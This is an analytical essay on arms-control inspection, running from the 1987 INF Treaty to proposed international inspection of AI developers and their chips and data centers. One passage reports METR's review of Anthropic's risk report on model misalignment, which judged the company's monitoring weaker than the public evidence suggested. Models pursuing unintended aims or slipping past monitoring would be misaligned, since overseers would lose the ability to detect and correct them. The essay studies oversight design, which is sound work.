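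The ban gave Washington a good reason to drop inspectors at the factory gates, but not to drop searches for hidden missiles. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ban can need closer monitoring than a limit. A few secret nuclear weapons hardly affect the balance of power if a country may keep a hundred, but they affect it a great deal if it may keep none. On the other hand, a single sighting is enough to prove cheating under a ban. The White House mentioned only the argument for less inspection.

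Bombers are a better test, because nobody was proposing to ban them. On December 8, the day of the signing, Marshal Sergey Akhromeev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, offered inspections to count the bombs on each bomber under a future strategic arms treaty. According to a record published by the National Security Archive, Paul Nitze answered, "We cannot agree to that." The ban on intermediate-range missiles had no bearing on that refusal.

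In 1988 William Burns, Adelman's successor, told Congress that anywhere-anytime inspection "unnecessarily places at risk U.S. national security interests". The word "unnecessarily" leaves some room for the argument based on the ban, but the harm he described was to American security. The ban seems to have mattered most as a reason the administration could give in public.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

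In Coe and Vaynman's model, state A wants to prevent state B from secretly building weapons. In each period, A either offers B a share of whatever they are disputing or takes a costly action, such as attacking or building its own weapons. B decides whether to allow monitoring and whether to accept the offer. It then chooses whether to invest in new weapons, at a cost k and with a probability λ of success.

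If B invests, A notices with probability τ, which is higher when B is open to monitoring than when A has only its satellites and spies. But openness also lets A learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race, such as where B's forces are weak.

An agreement has to meet two requirements. The "transparency requirement" is that B must expect to lose by cheating:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − P)

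S is the total gain from having an agreement, and δ is the weight both states give the next period relative to the present one. W is what B would get once it had the new weapons, and P is what it would get if A caught and punished it. The left side is the gain B puts at risk, multiplied by the chance that A discovers its cheating. A discovers it if the weapons program succeeds, because everyone then learns of it, or if the program fails and A detects the attempt. The right side is the expected benefit of the new weapons minus their cost. Better monitoring raises the left side, so deterring B requires a minimum level of monitoring.

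The "security requirement" sets a maximum on how much inspections can reveal. If A learned too much, it would do better to break the agreement and exploit what it knew, so B will not accept inspections that reveal that much. An agreement is possible only if the minimum needed to deter cheating is no higher than this maximum. If deterring B required inspectors to catch 60 percent of its attempts to cheat, but any system that caught more than 50 percent revealed too much, no inspection system would satisfy both states.

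If satellites alone provide enough monitoring, the two states can agree without inspectors, as they did in SALT I. If inspection reveals nothing of military value, they can always agree, however tempting it is to cheat, because the inspected state can open itself completely.

The trade-off is more severe for small, mobile weapons that resemble permitted ones, because they need closer inspection, and for weapons near other secrets, because inspecting them does more harm. Intermediate-range missiles met both conditions. Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in very different cases. Between the world wars the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but Britain resisted inspection of its other forces because it feared exposing what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and his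 security service. He had little weaponry left to hide, but the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was trying to overthrow him.

The trade-off also helps to explain Moscow's change of mind. In August 1986 the Politburo discussed inspections in the talks on conventional forces. According to the appendix by Coe and Vaynman, Akhromeev objected that inspectors would discover how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions were and "see all that shame". The politicians overruled him. Shevardnadze had begun to argue that the inspections were "harmless enough", and Soviet leaders came to believe that the generals were mostly protecting themselves. Soviet leaders were therefore becoming less worried about what inspections would reveal shortly before concern began to grow in Washington.

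The chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, wrote in his memoir that accepting the same monitoring as the Soviets sometimes looked like "a very expensive trade off". According to an October 1987 newspaper article cited in the appendix, the CIA wanted no on-site inspections at all.

The model fits the missile talks less well than its authors suggest. They place the anywhere-anytime proposal in the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, when both sides thought the trade-off severe, and the milder inspections in the second round, from 1985 to 1987. But their source for the proposal is the Christian Science Monitor article of March 1987. The American delegation presented the proposal that same week, well into the second round, when, by their account, Washington had already turned to more limited inspections. Washington changed its mind less than six months later, so the prospect of Soviet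 acceptance is a more likely cause than a slow reassessment between rounds.

The model also does not explain why a government would propose an inspection system that is unsafe for itself. Both states know all the costs from the start, so neither has reason to be surprised by its own proposal. The appendix extends the model to two states that monitor each other, but this does not solve the problem. Taken strictly, the security requirement is about the risk that the Soviets would abandon the treaty after seeing a secret aircraft. No one in Washington argued that they would; the agencies feared a steady loss of secrets. Despite these objections, the general idea still explains why Washington could not accept the broad right of inspection it had asked for.

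### A worked illustration

Some invented numbers can illustrate how the proposal could have looked attractive in March and dangerous in August.

Let p be the chance that Moscow accepts, V the value of inspecting the Soviets, C the cost of being inspected and R the political gain from a Soviet refusal. The demand is then worth

p(V − C) + (1 − p)R

Suppose V is 6 and R is 2, and that being inspected would harm one government a lot (C = 10) and another much less (C = 4).

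| Chance of acceptance | Value of the demand if C = 10 | Value of the demand if C = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −3.4 | 2 |

The government with little to lose from inspections is sincere, in that it would gladly go through with them. The government with much to lose gains only if Moscow refuses. At a 5 percent chance of acceptance, the demand is worth almost the same to both, and both will make it. The demand is always worth 6p more to the sincere government, where p is the chance of acceptance, so the difference grows from 0.3 to 5.4 as that chance rises from 5 to 90 percent.

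When p is low, the government itself may also not see the difference. With p at 0.05, the demand is worth making for any C below 44, so an official who is sure of a refusal has almost no reason to find out whether C is 4 or 10. With p at 0.9, it is worth making only if C is below about 6.2, so an official has a strong reason to find out. When p is low, an official who knows that C is too high and one who has never looked into it will therefore both support the proposal, which makes the first two explanations hard to separate using evidence from before the summer of 1987.

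The formula leaves out the possibility of backing down, and the easier that is, the safer it is to ask for too much. If a government loses only 1 in embarrassment by withdrawing a demand the other side has accepted, instead of 4 by going through with it, the demand is worth −0.7 at p = 0.9 and breaks even at p = 2/3.

Officials in the same government can also estimate these values differently. The hard-liners whom TIME described thought p was low and valued R. The Pentagon's verification expert, who said he was not afraid of a Soviet yes, thought V exceeded C. The agencies that had objected in 1984 thought C exceeded V. In August the White House said V had fallen. All of them could tolerate the same proposal while p was close to zero, but they had to settle their disagreement once p rose.

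This combination fits the evidence better than any single explanation. The risk to American secrets was real, and it came up again in the other negotiations. Officials could put off dealing with it because they expected Moscow to refuse, and the worldwide ban gave them a reason to retreat that they could defend publicly.

### How to recognize a sincere demand in advance

To judge whether a demand is sincere before the other side answers, an observer can look for spending that is useful only if the answer is yes. Suppose that preparing for inspectors, by moving secret work out of sight and training escorts, costs 1 and lowers C from 10 to 4. If the chance of a yes is p = 0.9, the expected saving is 5.4, well above the cost of preparing, but at p = 0.05 it is only 0.3, which is less than that cost.

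Preparing for inspections is good evidence that a government expects inspectors and intends to let them in. Failing to prepare is weaker evidence of bad faith, because a sincere government that expected the other side to refuse would also save the money.

Trial inspections at home are the most convincing sign that a government intends to admit inspectors, if they include the places it most wants to protect and use the same short notice it demands from others. It could easily stage a visit to a few harmless sites. To pass legislation, a government must say publicly how inspectors would get into private property, which gives opponents a chance to defeat the bill. Budgeting for escorts, screens and aircraft takes money from other programs. Consulting site owners alerts the people most likely to object, so a government that didn't intend to admit inspectors would rather avoid it.

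| Sign | What Washington had done by August 1987 | What it did later |
|---|---|---|
| Trial inspections | Tested factory-gate equipment at Sandia, with no known rehearsals at the bases and plants | Practiced at all 31 American sites from April 1988 |
| Legislation | Passed no law, with officials unsure whether they needed one | Passed a law for chemical weapons inspections in 1998 |
| Budget and staff | Had no inspection agency | Set one up in January 1988 |
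| Consultation | Consulted the five allied host governments, but not contractors as far as is known | Faced complaints from Congress that it had not consulted before signing |

Moscow could have checked most of this in the newspapers and the congressional record. It would have found that Washington was fairly serious about monitoring factory gates, had at least asked its allies about inspections in Europe, and had done almost nothing to prepare for inspections of suspect sites. The final treaty restored monitoring at the gates but not the right to inspect suspect sites. This is a single case, however, and Sandia's work is better evidence that Washington wanted to monitor a Soviet plant than that it was ready to have its own monitored.

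### The case for asking too much

Even if the demand was insincere, it may have done some good. After the retreat, the treaty still provided for more inspection than any earlier arms treaty between the two countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) describes it as the first in American history to allow American inspectors on Soviet soil and Soviet inspectors on American soil. The National Security Archive traces the treaty's inspection rules to the March proposal. If Washington had opened with the terms it eventually signed, Soviet negotiators might have bargained those down too.

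An excessive demand also invites the other side to test it. Gorbachev accepted the principle of inspection, asked for more, and learned within months how much the Americans would really allow.

How much credit the demand deserves depends on what Moscow would have done without it. Soviet leaders had overruled Akhromeev seven months before the March proposal, and Soviet officials had already considered inspections of missile factories in papers prepared for Reykjavik. In 1987 Yuli Vorontsov, the head of the Soviet delegation in the missile talks, said that the American plan would take inspectors only to the factory gates and that his government wanted to let them inside. The Soviet government might well have agreed to the final terms if Washington had proposed them from the start.

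## Inspecting AI developers: who would let inspectors in

In 1987 Washington asked for inspections that it would have had to accept in return, and OpenAI did much the same in 2023. On May 22 of that year, three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed an international authority to oversee the most advanced AI projects. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civilian nuclear plants. The authority would cover every project above a certain level of capability or computing power, and would have the right to "inspect systems, require audits" and limit how companies released their models.

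The three men suggested that companies could begin by voluntarily adopting some of the rules such an agency might impose. They did not discuss who would employ the inspectors, how much notice a company would get or what it could refuse to show. A short blog post did not need to settle these questions, but Washington got into trouble in 1987 over details like these.

### OpenAI's position in 2026

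OpenAI has not withdrawn the idea, but it has become vaguer about inspection. At the 2026 AI summit in India, Altman said the world may need "something like an IAEA" that could respond quickly to events, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). On June 8, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) called for an international organization that could coordinate a slowdown in AI development, but they did not mention inspection.

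In the Financial Times on July 1, Altman proposed an American-led forum that would set standards and share AI technology with the countries and companies that followed them. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that he named the IAEA as one model, alongside the bodies that set aviation and financial rules.

OpenAI's most concrete proposals now concern American law. On September 9, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief of global affairs, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and independent assessments of the leading developers. He also wanted international standards for when development should slow or stop, but did not mention international inspectors. He wanted the federal government to set rules for the independent assessors' qualifications, security and access to "highly sensitive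 information". American officials had done little planning of this kind when they wrote the March 1987 proposal.

OpenAI's 2026 documents do not make clear whether the company would let a foreign inspector into a data center. Calling this a retreat would be too strong, because Altman still points to the IAEA, which is best known for its inspectors.

The other leading laboratories have taken similar positions. In June the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for an American-led coalition to set AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). By mid-July each had published his own plan. Constantin's *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (2026) found that the three agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modeled his plan on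 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. By September the three companies were discussing a body that would test models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. An American company can accept testers from an American-led body much more easily than inspectors from Beijing.

### What inspectors would do

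Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published the most detailed plan for foreign inspection, a draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers want the world to stop short of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead the agreement and hold a veto over its decisions.

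The draft treaty measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would have prohibited training it.

Earlier plans were more gradual than the 2025 draft, under which inspectors start work in the first months. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put trial inspections of data centers in the last of five phases of building an international agency, after governments had tested models together and agreed on safeguards.

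The inspections would begin with a count of chips. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would also hand over a register of its clusters, listing their locations and the type and number of their chips, and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would check the register and could watch when an owner moved chips. The INF Treaty also began with an exchange of data and baseline inspections.

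Some of the counting might not need a visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) includes a method that times how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server. The paper classes this method as new but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive.

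Other inspectors would monitor chip factories and follow each new AI chip from fabrication to a declared data center. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues cite portal monitoring under the INF Treaty as a precedent, but admit that a chip's function is harder to see from outside than a missile's.

The small number of factories would help. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. But Washington and Beijing would need Taiwan's cooperation, as the superpowers in 1987 needed the consent of the countries that hosted their missiles. Taiwan's status makes getting its cooperation far more delicate. The draft suggests that Taiwan could declare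 itself bound by the treaty without signing it.

The third task is to check how owners use their chips. Before a medium-sized training run, the developer would report all its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Every declared data center would also be monitored continuously by people, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. Inspectors could repeat some of a site's declared computations to see whether the results match.

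The draft goes well beyond the INF Treaty, which kept the inspectors at Votkinsk outside the gate. A foreign inspector would read the instructions for making the product, and American and Chinese auditors would work inside some high-risk organizations, including former AI research companies.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from April 2026, judges that governments could begin physical inspections of data centers now, since there is no technical obstacle. But such inspections take a lot of labor and cannot be continuous. The survey also cites an earlier judgment that the most demanding kind of audit, which combines short-notice visits with destructive tests of sample chips, is not yet feasible.

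### Suspected sites and the veto

Under the 2025 draft, inspectors could also visit undeclared sites. The host would have to let them in within 24 hours of the decision to inspect, and until then officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each country would face at most 20 such visits a year, the same as the INF Treaty's first quota of short-notice visits. Both the challenger and the host would have to approve the inspectors.

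Scher and colleagues say they modeled this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed its voting rule. Inspections under the convention go ahead unless its council votes to stop them, while their procedure requires unanimous approval from a council that at first consists of the United States and China. If Washington suspected a secret data center in China, Beijing could block an inspection by voting no, without breaching the treaty.

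The draft gives the two countries that matter most, the United States and China, the right of refusal that the March 1987 proposal ruled out. This may make the treaty easier to sign, but it also makes inspection of a suspected site in either country voluntary. Scher and colleagues count the INF Treaty among the agreements with "challenge-like inspections", but that description is too generous because INF inspectors could go only to listed sites.

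The weakness matters because small data centers are hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors and six included challenge inspections, but only three included inspections of chip factories. They concluded that hidden computing power would escape detection first as developers learned to do more with fewer chips.

Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, a research group, used public records and satellite images to locate large facilities that house 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the group looked only for large facilities, and that it traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, leaving 4.5 million with less certain owners.

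Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the prohibited level of training. At the same efficiency, 1,000 H100s would need about 12 days. A site with 1,000 chips would be roughly a tenth of the size satellites can reliably detect. Its owner could finish a prohibited run before another government had agreed to ask for a visit.

Nitze's argument that hidden missiles would soon lose their value does not apply to AI, because a secret data center could train a model within weeks and its owner could then send the model elsewhere. An AI treaty would therefore depend on challenge inspections more than the INF Treaty did, unless governments could keep track of nearly every chip. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips from the factory would reduce the problem to finding those that already exist. But they consider only technical feasibility and set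 aside sovereignty, law and commerce, the issues on which the March 1987 proposal failed.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed to talk. On September 25, 2026, during a visit by Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Under the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the governments would "exchange views on risks and benefits", meet again by November and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's State Council published nearly the same wording the next day, but kept the term AI. Beijing then described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The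 Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement, Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026).

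No inspection terms from either meeting are public. There is also no public agreement to exchange data on chips or data centers, which would have to come before inspections. The two governments have not yet gotten as far as Reagan and Gorbachev did at the Reykjavik summit, where the two leaders at least agreed that there would be inspections.

In July, former American officials argued that talks on AI safety would give Washington useful insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Richard Perle had made much the same case for inspecting Soviet plants. It is a good argument for an American audience, but it might make Chinese officials who read it more wary of the talks.

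American policy on foreign access to AI models has become stricter. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order restricting that access forced Anthropic to briefly pull two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, SiliconANGLE reported. Anthropic restored Fable 5 within weeks. A government that worries about foreigners using American models remotely is unlikely to welcome Chinese officials into the buildings where those models run.

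### The outsiders already inside

American laboratories do let in some outsiders, but on very different terms. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators desks, badges and access to the company's training and safety procedures. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that the evaluators would be free to publish their main findings, including what access the company had denied them, without Anthropic's editorial control. Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, expressed support within hours.

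Within a week, the evaluators set out their own conditions for working inside Anthropic and OpenAI in a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

A review by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, shows how much access can matter. Anthropic had published a report concluding that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. Anthropic let METR see examples it had left out of the public version. On October 20, in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm.

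After seeing the unpublished examples, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR also called Anthropic's public report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic gave a critic material that hurt its case, and the critic said so publicly. But Anthropic had chosen what to show, and METR still could not settle the main question.

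On December 3 the White House published deadlines it had agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company would hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum standards for its safety controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes the pledges as voluntary. Amodei wants to make audits mandatory, with evaluators inside the companies, and suggested letting the government block training or releases. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that the industry would bend the rules in its own favor, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026).

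None of this is foreign inspection. A company chooses its own evaluators and auditors, can bind them by contract and can sue them if they leak. A domestic regulator, which the company does not choose, still answers to the government that protects the company's secrets, whereas a Chinese inspector would answer to a government with strong reason to want them. Working with evaluators could still help a company prepare, because it learns which documents, machines and people an outsider needs to see.

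### Inspectors in both directions

American officials saw the 1987 proposal differently once they imagined Soviet inspectors at American plants. We can imagine the same for AI. Under a treaty like the 2025 draft, a Chinese team might visit a data center in Texas where an American company trains and runs its models, the same week that an American team visits a comparable site in Guizhou, in southwestern China.

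| What the site may hold | Chinese team in Texas | American team in Guizhou | Device from the missile and chemical talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Leading models that the company keeps secret | Unreleased models, since Chinese developers publish many of the others | Portal monitoring, applied to data lines |
| Training methods | Techniques some months ahead of China's | Ways to get more out of scarce chips | Managed access, unless inspectors must read the code |
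| Customer data | Questions and files from businesses and individuals | The same, from Chinese users | Managed access |
| Government work | Military and intelligence use of commercial models | The same, with a less clear line between company and state | A list of declared sites that leaves out secret ones |
| Cryptographic findings | Weaknesses in codes that protect the internet | Any similar Chinese discoveries | None that works well |

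Model weights are the numbers, learned in training, that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Inspectors do not need them to count chips, and the 2025 draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices. But the treaty's technical body may ask for copies of models from monitored training runs, and it must pass everything it receives to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. This conflicts with another article, which bars governments from models they did not train. Negotiators would have to decide which rule takes precedence.

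Portal monitoring might keep inspectors away from the weights altogether. A data center's equivalent of the exit road at Magna is the cable that connects its machines to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring at that point. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the data. With it, an inspector who did not read a record at the time can check later whether someone has altered it. Such a system could help show whether a site's declarations were complete, but it would not by itself show what the chips were doing.

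How much inspectors could learn about training methods depends on the treaty. Under the 2025 draft, developers could use only approved methods in monitored runs, so the code should contain nothing new. Under a looser agreement that let companies keep competing, an inspector who checked the code would see their latest ideas. A near-total halt could therefore be easier to inspect than a limit, as the administration argued about missiles in August 1987. A government that expected the treaty to collapse would still find the older methods worth learning.

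Customer data should be easier to protect, at least when inspectors only count. It is harder to protect when they repeat a computation to check it, because they need the original input, which might be a hospital's records. They could repeat the computation on a sealed machine that reports only whether the results match, but both sides would have to trust the machine.

Government work raises the same problem that defeated the American negotiators. The INF Treaty could leave secret sites off its list, but a treaty that lists every cluster above 16 H100s would have to include the intelligence agencies' clusters and their locations. Martin Faga, the spy-satellite chief, had refused to put such details in writing even for American intelligence staff. The draft proposes more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other countries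 might find this unfair. A government that wanted to cheat would do it at a site it called sensitive.

The last item in the table dates from December 5, 2026, when the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that unreleased models had helped each company find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the American government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods.

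A Chinese inspector could learn such a method from a few pages of mathematics, without stealing a model. The INF Treaty's size rule, which kept inspectors out of filing cabinets, cannot protect those pages from someone whose job is to check what a computer has been doing. A quota on visits would not help much either, because one visit at the wrong moment would be enough. The company could do the work elsewhere, but under the draft any other large cluster would also be a declared site.

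The American team in Guizhou would probably learn less about methods and more about Chinese capacity. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips to China, so an accurate register would show how many had reached China anyway and how good China's own chips were. Beijing might therefore dislike the chip count most, even though it would be the least intrusive task in Texas. Marshal Akhromeev had the same worry about Soviet divisions in 1986. If China had more computing power than Washington believed, it might want to hide that too.

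### What missiles do not have in common with models

An inspector who measured a rocket motor at Magna left with only its dimensions, and building a copy would have taken a factory. An AI model can be copied without one, and because the original stays in place, its owner may not notice. Destroying a model is also harder to prove than destroying a missile. The Soviets knew there was one fewer cruise missile when the Americans sawed one in half, but inspectors who watch a company delete a model can't tell from that whether other copies remain.

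Data centers are also more complicated to enter than missile plants. Most are private, and one company may own the building, another the chips and a third the model, while thousands of customers use it. American lawyers worried in 1987 about who could consent to a search, and that question would come up several times in a single data center. Scher and colleagues suggest both buying out owners and writing new obligations into statutes. American law might allow either, but Congress would have to agree.

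A more basic difficulty is that counting chips does not show what they are used for. A missile of a banned type was illegal wherever it stood, but the same chips can run a permitted chatbot in the morning and train a prohibited model at night. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can check, while nobody has a comparable way to measure the harm an AI system might do. This applies more to models than to hardware. Inspectors can measure power use and network traffic, and training with 2025 methods needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did.

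That last difference has become less useful. Scher and colleagues concentrated on training because, in August 2025, existing models did not seem able to contribute much to AI research just by running. They warned that if this changed, a treaty would need more invasive controls. In September 2026 Lehane wrote that AI was already speeding up parts of the research behind the next generation of models, and that agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. So an inspector who found only finished models running could no longer conclude that nothing important was happening.

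AI inspection could be easier than missile inspection in one respect. Inspectors who measure a missile learn its size, but software might let them check one fact about a chip and learn nothing else. Belfield describes a 2023 proposal to send a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run, and the auditor learns only whether it is in use. If such methods worked, a government could check a rival's compliance without seeing many of its secrets.

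Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that secure monitoring built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and they think owners could get around today's versions. So they would start with human inspectors who have physical access to the chips, and move to remote checks later. Inspections would therefore be most intrusive in the first years, before either government had any experience of the other's inspectors.

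### Whether the laboratories would retreat

Washington retreated from anywhere-anytime missile inspections in 1987, after Moscow had accepted the principle of inspection. No government has publicly accepted foreign inspection of AI developers, so no laboratory has yet had to choose between keeping to its stated position on inspection and protecting its secrets. A company risks little by calling for international inspectors when none are about to arrive, so it could make that call whether or not it meant it.

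The evidence from domestic access is more useful because it involves real outsiders, and some of it is encouraging. Amodei made his promise without waiting for a law or for his competitors. METR published a harsh judgment based partly on material that Anthropic had kept from the public. In September OpenAI endorsed California bills on independent assessors and on standards for AI auditors, after both had passed the legislature and might become law. Lehane said the company was now supporting some bills it had not endorsed before.

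There are also reasons for doubt. Ough recalls that OpenAI announced a unit for controlling superintelligence in 2023 and dissolved it within a year. He also suggests that Amodei's promise might keep legislators from interfering. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, the pursuit of profit and resistance from Trump as obstacles to any coordinated slowdown. Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and a company in that position has more to lose from a leak or a bad report.

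There is almost no public evidence on whether AI developers would let foreign inspectors in. Signs such as rehearsals at the most secret sites would have shown that Washington was serious about inspections in 1987, and they would be just as informative about AI developers. No AI laboratory is publicly known to have practiced for a visit by Chinese officials.

Any retreat might come from the government rather than the laboratories. In 1987 the strongest known objections came from inside the government. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House task force that negotiated the December deadlines. His agencies could therefore object before Washington made an offer, which would be an improvement on 1987, but they could also prevent an offer even if every laboratory were willing.

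An earlier test should come from the auditors whom the six companies promised to hire by the end of December 2026. If the auditors ask for material that would embarrass a company or expose its methods, the company will have to decide whether to hand it over. The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish.
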